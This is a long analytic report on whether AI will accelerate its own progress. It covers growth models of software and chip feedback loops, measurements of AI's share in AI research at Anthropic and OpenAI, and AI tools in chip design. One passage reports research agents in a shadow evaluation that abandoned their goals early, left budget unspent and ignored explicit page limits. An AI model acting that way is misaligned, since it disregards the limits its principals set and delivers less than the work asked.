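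Investors still finance most of what the leading AI companies spend, with revenue covering the rest, so the loop depends largely on expectations. Spending can outpace the value that AI produces, and the loop can stop if investors lose confidence. The companies also capture only part of that value. Experiments that asked people how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots suggest that users gain far more than the companies earn, and the companies cannot spend users' gains on chips.

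The size of the economy eventually limits spending on compute. An industry that spent 1% of world output and tripled its spending every year would need all of world output after a little over four years. Unless AI raises GDP by then, compute has to grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP and count it among the best arguments against acceleration.

Data can create its own feedback loop, in which economic growth driven by AI generates more data, which improves AI and adds further to growth. How much this helps depends on how scarce good data is. One view is that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of training text and heavy spending on the examples and practice environments used after basic training. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, while practice environments are more promising because AI can help build them.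 Another view is that better algorithms mostly let companies get more out of the data they already have, in which case data will not become a bottleneck. Figures on data spending would help settle this, but hardly any are public.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

All of these routes involve work that differs from software research, such as chip engineering or serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into software research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while growth in AI's usefulness elsewhere does not.

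Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each algorithmic gain reaches them, and on whether that share is falling. Suppose the software loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, so each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 7%. If the response of broad capabilities to better algorithms weakens by 13% with each doubling, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7% per doubling. Research inside an AI company would then accelerate while the progress visible outside it slowed.

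The response could weaken because an agent can practise on algorithms almost without limit, while many practical jobs offer little data and no quick way to check the result. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so scaling could plausibly carry AI past human researchers on such problems first. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, wherever a machine can check the answer, so it would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

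They also point out that the clean split is a strong simplification. An AI that was good only at raising benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The effect on the production stack then depends largely on which kind of capability chip engineering needs, because a computer can simulate a circuit design but a new etching process has to work on a real wafer.

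### Forethought's odds of acceleration

Forethought gives the most specific numbers for the full stack and explains them in a companion note, which it describes as rough and mainly qualitative. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) judge each loop by *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For software, *r* is the same as the return to research, and the threshold is again 1.

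Their historical example is human population growth. Starting from 200 million, successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to grow it. Such a loop can end when people stop turning its output back into input. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, although the world can feed more people than ever, because richer parents have fewer children.

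For software, the note uses estimates of *r* from several kinds of program: about 1.4 for training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints) and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. After adjusting for gains in ability as well as efficiency, and for limited experimental compute, the authors estimate *r* at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give the software loop roughly even odds of accelerating.

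For chip technology they start from a much higher *r* of about 5, because each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They assume that thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which lowers *r* to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips also let developers train more capable models. They reduce it to about 4 because the easiest gains are found first, and cut it again because experts believe that the current kind of chip is approaching its limits. They put the odds for this loop at about 65%.

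An *r* near 4 would be so far above the threshold that 65% looks low. The authors evidently don't fully trust the estimate, and they have reason not to. The step from 5 to 3 assumes that more thinking improves chips even when the number of laboratories, test wafers and machines stays the same. If thinking and physical experiments are complements, as researchers and computing power may be in software, a shortage of test wafers would soon limit what extra AI engineers could achieve.

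For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already gives an *r* of 1. Any improvement in robot technology pushes *r* higher. Scarce minerals could push it lower, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The odds here are about 80%, assuming robots can do all the physical work.

The paper combines the loops by adding their values of *r*. If software had an *r* of 0.6 and chip technology had an *r* of 0.7, neither would accelerate alone, but their total of 1.3 would be enough for acceleration. Combining the loops raises the paper's estimate of the odds of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and to about 90% for the full stack.

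The addition works only if a software gain provides as many extra AI workers for chip research as for software research, and those workers do all the chip research. In the network model, this means the cross-links are at full strength. If chipmakers used AI for only a fraction of their research, the simple sum would be too high. The odds for the full stack are based on the assumption that software gains reach the factory, so they cannot help to test whether that happens.

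Davidson and his coauthors give lower combined odds than they would if the three loops were independent, because the loops share weaknesses and could fail together. With independence, the chance that at least one loop could sustain itself would be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three, before counting cases where two loops too weak to sustain themselves alone could do so together. Both chip loops would weaken if more compute stopped producing more intelligence, and all three would weaken if more intelligence stopped helping research. The estimates also exclude regulation, conflict and any decision to slow down, which Davidson and his coauthors say would lower the odds.

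### Time and parallel work

The value of *r* does not indicate how long a loop takes. Davidson and colleagues count 200 people working for one year as the same research input as 100 people working for two. This assumption favors a huge AI workforce, because some research steps have to follow one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* addresses this problem. In the conventional model, one can infer an explosion from history if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs to research. But the historical inputs grew over many years, and a million AI researchers who all start at once may not achieve what a smaller group achieved in sequence.

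The philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to reach than economics-inspired models suggest. He points to the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. If each trip takes at least a year, ten years allow at most ten trips, and each can multiply AI's abilities only by a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not reach a singularity unless the trips kept getting shorter.

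Time lags slow the physical stages most. At three years per fab, a six-year period would cover only two rounds of the chip production loop, so any growth explosion within that period would have to come mostly from software or from chips that existing fabs could make.

### How far each loop could run

An acceleration also needs room for further improvement. Forethought measures this room in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. Its estimates appear below with the odds of acceleration.

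| Loop | Odds that it accelerates alone | Odds together with the earlier loops | Room for growth alone | Room together with the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude | 12 |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% | 5 | 23 |

The software figure assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 calculations to train. A person learns with about 10^24, so software should be able to improve by five orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do. The other seven orders of magnitude are a guess at how far software could surpass the brain. The estimate for chip technology is about two orders of magnitude of improvement within the current technology, and about six before chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing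 one bit of information. Energy limits chip production. Power captured on Earth allows five more orders of magnitude, and capturing all the sun's energy would add another nine.

These are estimates of ultimate limits, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) also describes its methods as rough. An earlier version of the essay estimated that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude. One commenter found this implausible because evolution has heavily optimised how children learn in their first years, which leaves less room to improve on the brain. The authors agreed that it sounded like a lot, but pointed out that they were estimating an ultimate limit. Another commenter objected to measuring the gains in orders of magnitude, because some algorithms improve by a factor that grows with the size of the problem, which no fixed number can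 express.

If the room for progress is anywhere near this large, progress could become very fast before it levelled off. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at one doubling of effective compute a day, compared with about one every three months when its essay was published. It notes that engineers can test some improvements to finished models within a day, and that fruit flies, whose brains are small computers, can double their numbers in days. The fruit fly comparison is weak, as Forethought partly concedes, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software.

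They consider three scenarios plausible. In the gradual one, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and picks up only after AI and robots take over chip production, with effective compute eventually doubling within months or less. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the hardware loops drive growth later. In the rapid one, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before software levels off. This scenario needs the strongest link from software to factories, because AI has to speed up construction and machine building as well as design.

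### Energy, refits and human hands

Commenters on the essay corrected its account of the physical stages on two points, and the authors accepted both. The first was about energy. One commenter expected AI to enlarge the whole economy rather than automate only the chip supply chain, because at the very least the power supply must also grow. The commenter still thought a direct push to automate chip production would account for most of the acceleration. The authors agreed with the substance and said they had explained it badly. Their limit for chip production already depends on energy, so a loop that made only chips would soon lack the power to run them.

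The second correction was that new chip technology can take longer than the months the essay allows, because improvements to ASML's machines often require new factories. The delay doesn't change the estimate of *r*, since a slow loop can accelerate too, but it moves part of chip research from a cycle of months to one of years. AI could then be designing better chipmaking machines long before anyone could use them.

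Physical production might also speed up before capable robots arrive. *The industrial explosion* describes an early phase in which AI directs human workers and raises their productivity to near or above that of the best workers today. Because this requires only cognitive advances, it could spread fairly quickly, subject to regulation and people's willingness to adapt. It would enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor. Further demand for physical work could then drive the development of robots. In a growth model, this phase would let software gains raise physical output early, but only by a limited amount.

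### The size of the links

None of these models shows how large the cross-links are. In the two-sector example, progress slows if a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of hardware improvements by 0.1%, and accelerates if the increase is 0.3%. No available measurement could distinguish these cases. Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work the task of extending their calibration to treat software, hardware and data as separate sectors.

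Estimating the link would require measuring how much faster a chip company improves its products after switching to a better AI model, with its laboratories, machines and staff unchanged. AI companies can observe their own research, but this evidence would have to come from firms like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. These firms control much of the chip loop, so a better model helps there only to the extent that they adopt it.

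The links may not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute. With both at 10, capability is 100. If automated research raises algorithmic efficiency to 100 while compute stays at 10, capability is still 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If compute then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In this case, software research would have sped up greatly, but people outside it would notice only once more chips arrived.

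## Experiments and company records on automated AI research

The strength of the software loop depends on how much AI already adds to AI research. Independent researchers have tested this in small controlled experiments that outsiders can check. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures from their own records, which cover the work that matters most but which outsiders mostly cannot verify.

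### Developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment used models from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

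Assigning AI use at random matters because developers normally choose when to use it. If they use it mostly on easy tasks, the tasks done with AI will be faster than the others whether or not AI helps.

METR published follow-up data on how AI affects developers' speed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero. The true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. Presumably those were the tasks where AI would have helped most. Such experiments get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

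Parity compares the loss from taking AI away with the loss from taking people away. The trials estimate the first loss, but they don't show what the AIs would do without the developers, and maintaining open-source software is only partly like AI research.

### Tasks that a program can score

Benchmarks instead test AI working without a person. Most benchmarks of AI research give an agent a goal and use a program to score the result. In CORE-Bench, for example, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. RE-Bench sets seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under the same time limits. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed time to improve small language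 models.

Results are uneven even on tasks that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues compare recent system cards, the reports AI companies publish about new models. The models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but the models solved few of the complex debugging problems.

In one of Anthropic's own tasks, Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, gentic.news reports.

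The value of this improvement depends on how much of a project's time is spent running the code. If the original code took 52 minutes to run, the 2025 version would take about 17 minutes and the 2026 version one minute. A researcher who does nothing but run this code can now do 52 experiments in the time one used to take. But if the run is one step in a day of other work, the 2025 model had already saved about two-thirds of the time that faster code could save. The original code was also far from optimal, since it could be made 52 times faster. The code that AI companies use for their largest models probably has less room for improvement, because engineers have spent years and a lot of money on it.

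These results bear on adequacy because they show that an AI agent working alone can make some improvements to AI software. But people chose the goal, wrote the program that measures success, and decided that this piece of code was worth speeding up. An AI research sector without humans would have to do all of this itself.

### Open-ended questions

Researchers have tried to test this missing part by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. This is weak evidence because peer review is very inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also easily submit many papers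 and report only the ones that get in.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, use a method they call shadow evaluation. They ask an agent to answer the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

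They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for running experiments, and full access to a computer and the web.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. The highest mark on any one criterion was 3 out of 4, for the first paper's originality. They objected mainly to unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

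The logs show how the projects went wrong. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI tools reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also finished with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, and ignored explicit limits on paper length.

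Some of these failures look easy to fix with a better program around the model, which could enforce a page limit or stop an agent from finishing early. It is probably harder to add, from outside the model, the judgment to recognize when a result is too weak to publish or when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, so the cause is not just one model or one set of tools.

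Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Such biases could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but probably not a good paper into a 1 out of 6. A bigger limitation is that newer models have since come out. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with models that include Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

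This experiment comes closer to a test of adequacy than any other evidence so far, because the agents ran a whole project by themselves. But their failure doesn't show that AI research is short of adequacy, which requires only some output, and much less than a publishable NeurIPS paper. Agents that cannot write such a paper could still make training code faster. Success would not have shown adequacy either, because people supplied the question, and research at an AI company also involves choosing among hundreds of questions, dividing up the chips and running very large training jobs.

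### How Anthropic rates its own automation

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research AI already does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it needs no human. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use by itself, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

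To build the index, Anthropic sampled internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and listed about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

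Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Part of the jump from 1% to 26% may come from the way the scale works. If much of the work was just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement in Claude would have moved much of it over that line. The index would then have risen sharply while the amount of research rose only a little. At least 64% of the work is now at AL3, so this could happen again.

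Another weakness is that Claude does the rating. A model may misjudge how much supervision a task needed if staff supervised it in unrecorded conversations. The scale also doesn't measure how good the result was or how much time it saved.

The index provides little evidence about adequacy, because it rates tasks individually and a project needs all of its tasks done. If a project had five tasks and AI led each with an independent probability of 26%, AI would lead all five in about one project in 840. The tasks that AI leads are probably concentrated in certain kinds of project, so the true share would be higher, though still well below 26%. A human also supervises the tasks that AI leads.

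The lack of any work at AL5 also doesn't prove that AI research falls short of adequacy. The index records what AI does, and a careful company may supervise work that AI could finish alone.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train or release a model. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

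OpenAI supports the claim mainly with figures on use. In August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. This doesn't mean that OpenAI has the equivalent of three extra researchers for each person, because an agent that watches a training run overnight adds hours of running time but perhaps only minutes of useful work. Monitoring is one of the uses that has grown most.

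Other figures suggest that OpenAI's staff are working differently. They post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because attendance fell. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its supply of chips has also grown a lot, so AI cannot account for all the extra experiments. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents write.

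OpenAI used an AI classifier to read researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without intervention.

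The count treats a small clarification and a complete rescue alike, as one intervention each. The sample also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes much of the open-ended work that the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. Four to eight hours is still at most one working day, while the definition of the intern includes tasks that take several days. The claim can still be true because the definition allows for human direction, but for the same reason it does not bring OpenAI close to showing adequacy.

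Ramez Naam, who also doubts the time-horizon charts, reads OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as close to flat. Agents can improve while their overall success rate stays flat, because researchers give harder tasks to better agents. Suppose agents improve from 80% to 85% on short tasks and from 40% to 45% on long ones, while long tasks grow from 20% to 35% of the total. The overall rate then falls from 72% to 71%. This explanation applies only to the overall rate. If success rates on tasks of equal difficulty are also nearly flat, then most of the growth in use comes from researchers delegating more, and the agents have improved little at this work.

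In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. The saving would be good evidence if people outside OpenAI could see which parts of the work the model did and how much help it had.

### What researchers say about their own speed

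None of these records measures how much faster research has become, so companies and METR have also asked the people doing the research to estimate the uplift from AI. These estimates have risen quickly.

| Who gave the estimate | Reported uplift |
|---|---|
| Technical workers in METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Heavy users of Claude, from an Anthropic system card | median 2, mean above 3 |
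| 130 research staff at Anthropic, March 2026 | median about 4 |
| Anthropic staff in informal Slack polls, October 2026 | as high as 12 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the METR survey and a figure of about 4 from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The figures for heavy users come from a discussion quoted in *wunan's shortform*. The heavy users' mean is well above their median, so a few very high answers pulled up the average, which is a reason for caution about the figure of 12. The Indian Express gave 12 as the staff's average, but Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes it as the upper end of what some employees said.

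METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys in May. It objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. The developers in the 2025 trial, for example, were wrong even about whether AI had helped. Their error of about 40 percentage points, though, is too small to turn a true uplift of 1 into a reported uplift of 4. People may now also be counting time saved on work they would not otherwise have done. If someone asks an agent to make ten charts but would otherwise have made two, the agent has saved the time for ten charts but has added much less than that to the research.

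Records of code output don't rely on anyone's memory. At Anthropic, the number of lines each engineer adds to the codebase per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what this implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, they could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise far exceeds that limit, so AI must also have sped up the other work, or each line must now need less of it, perhaps because the extra lines are less valuable. Line counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

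### How fast the models have improved

The best score on Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024. If researchers were four times as productive, one might expect AI to be improving much faster than before, so the steady rate seemed conclusive to people who doubted the surveys.

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering doubts that the statistics leave out, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2-fold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this share very uncertain.

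Part of the disagreement with the public index comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Using only public models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models' scores rule this out. Adding the latest scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The result surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial one.

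The two indexes also use different tests. Anthropic built its version on Epoch AI's method and data, but most of its benchmarks are internal, and too few models have results on both sets of tests to compare the scores directly. METR warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. The acceleration could be real but narrow. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

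METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers are also very uncertain about it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that he shares many of METR's conclusions but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development*, 2026). He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

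### Why progress lags behind reported uplift

Even a doubling is much less than the staff's estimates. Staff probably overstated the uplift, but the gap may also arise partly because labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training leading models went to researchers' pay. In a simple model where labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and a twelvefold uplift raises it by a factor of about 2.3. The twelvefold estimate, if correct, would therefore be roughly consistent with METR's result.

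Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking anyone, by treating a more capable model as a larger number of AI workers. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15% to 35% more AI workers. The effect on research then depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which no company has published. If that share were a tenth, the 16-point increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would have raised research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6. This is consistent with the fourfold uplift after the adjustment for labour, but far below a fourfold gain in research as a whole. However, the trade-off estimates date from 2023, before coding agents existed.

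There is also direct evidence of bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, and the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. OpenAI's records suggest that chips are scarce. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59%. Other projects took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost immediately. If researchers had been short of ideas or time instead of chips, more of that capacity would presumably have stood idle.

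METR, however, reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Both findings can be true, since a bottleneck can reduce the benefit of faster coding without stopping progress from speeding up.

Problems may also be getting harder. In the growth models, companies had to triple their research effort every year to keep progress steady. Suppose that this holds next year and that a company doubles its staff and chips. If AI makes this larger operation 1.5 times as productive, effort triples and the pace stays the same. The staff would be right that AI helps them, even though the index would show no acceleration.

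If staff have overestimated their uplift, losing AI tools would barely slow a company's progress. If AI is making up for research problems getting harder, losing it would slow progress sharply, even though the index had never shown a speed-up. A steady index is therefore poor evidence that AI contributes little.

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how far Anthropic is from parity. If the company's pace was 1 a year earlier and is 2 now, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would advance at 1.2 without AI. Losing the AIs would therefore reduce its progress by 40%. To reach parity, the AIs alone would have to advance faster than 1.2, and so faster than the whole company did a year earlier. The earlier pace already included some help from AI, and people who have reorganised their work around agents might do worse without them than they did before. Either effect would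 lower the 1.2 and make parity easier to reach.

No company has published an estimate of how fast AIs working alone would do AI research. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that Claude's independent contributions could soon matter more.

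## AI in chip design and process engineering: case evidence

The growth models left open how much improvements in AI speed up hardware research. Chip design is a good place to look for evidence, because engineers do most of it on computers and some of the largest AI companies design their own chips. But the public evidence consists of individual cases, and in most of them the company that built the tool also measured the gain.

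### From plan to wafer

A chip starts as an architecture, a plan of its processing units and memories and how they exchange data. Logic designers write the plan as code in a hardware language such as Verilog, and verification engineers test that code for bugs. Physical designers then decide where each part goes and how the wires run. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. Engineers there turn the layout into masks, the stencils through which light prints the pattern on silicon. Process engineers develop the manufacturing steps, which many chip designs share.

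*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report by the chip design company Verkor, estimates that bringing a leading chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody can patch a faulty circuit once it is in silicon.

Amdahl's law implies that greatly speeding up one of these steps may barely shorten the schedule. Suppose planning the layout takes one month of a 24-month project, and AI cuts it to a day. The chip would arrive about 4% sooner, or no sooner if the team was waiting for verification anyway.

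### Architecture and logic design

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that combines Gemini models with an automatic scorer. The models propose changes to a program, the scorer runs and grades each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The circuit is used for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. Engineers had already optimised it heavily, but AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove. The new version passed checks that it still worked correctly, and Google built it into an upcoming TPU. The case shows that a language model can improve a real AI chip, but Google has not published how much area or power the change saved.

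The same agent also sped up one of the kernels (small, constantly used routines) in Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only 4% to 5% of the training time, so even an instant kernel would have saved no more than that. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points on the ECI. AI did help to train its own successor here, but the effect was tiny and came through software, not the chip. The saving in labour was larger, since work that used to take experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

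Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the AlphaEvolve agent had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The agent had also taken two days to find better cache replacement policies (rules for what to discard when a fast memory fills up), while similar work had previously taken people months. This comparison is with Google's own past effort on one task, and Google does not say whether any TPU reached production earlier.

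Gains are harder to find where many people have already looked. Tom's Hardware reports that a language model needed 18 days to gain another 0.9% on a heavily studied set of processor benchmarks. Karandikar, a computer architecture researcher at Berkeley, still sees the result as a first sign that language models can design new logic as well as adjust existing settings. People came up with the new ideas, and the model worked out much of the detail.

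### Verification and whole processors

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, attempted every step from specification to layout. It received a 219-word description of a small processor and produced a finished layout in 12 hours without human help.

The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then built and tested each part separately. Next it ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with Spike's. Spike is a simulator that defines how processors built to the open RISC-V standard should behave. When one test produced the wrong value in a register, the agent searched the record of signals and found that the processor was still executing instructions it should have discarded after a jump. Once all the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports from the layout to make the design faster.

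The processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz target in the description. Its benchmark score is close to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The simple design handles one instruction at a time in a fixed order, and the reported area excludes the cache memory. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so nobody could manufacture it as it stands. No human team did the same job for comparison, and the 12 hours are not comparable to the 18 to 36 months that a commercial chip takes.

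Spike made verification much easier by supplying the correct result for every instruction. A new AI chip has no such ready-made reference, so engineers have to write one, and a mistake in it can pass into the chip. A chip sold in the millions also needs far more test coverage than running a few programs correctly. A follow-up cited in *CHIA* (2026) is closer to the hardware that matters for AI. According to its title, Verkor's agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

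People did more of the thinking in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), which used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The agents tested their processors on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Their evaluation record lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the physical board. The agents wrote and checked the code, while a human set the goals for each stage, suggested directions such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. OpenAI describes much the same division of work for its research intern.

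In these projects, agents completed logic design and basic testing quickly when a reliable reference existed. None of the projects took a commercial chip to production, so they don't show that agents shorten product schedules. If agents could also speed up commercial verification, that would matter more than any other gain in this stage, because most of the money goes to verification.

### AlphaChip and the argument over its baselines

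The longest-running case is AlphaChip, a chip layout system that Google described in *Nature* in 2021. It places macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memory arrays, on a grid one at a time. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it improves through trial and error, using a score for each finished layout. It trains on earlier chip blocks before it starts on a new one.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that match or beat those that take people weeks or months. Google used it for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and for 25 blocks of Trillium, two generations later. The Decoder reports, from Google's figures, that the wires were shorter than in layouts by Google's own experts, by 3.2% for the TPU v5e and 6.2% for Trillium.

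Critics doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's published code and found that it performed worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that repeatedly makes small changes to a layout. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, combined this test with an unpublished one from inside Google in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He objected that the *Nature* paper reported only five blocks, all proprietary, and did not describe the human designers it claimed to beat. He also pointed out that it gave the time saved as "days or weeks to hours" without breaking it down by stage, so some of those weeks could have been idle time or design changes.

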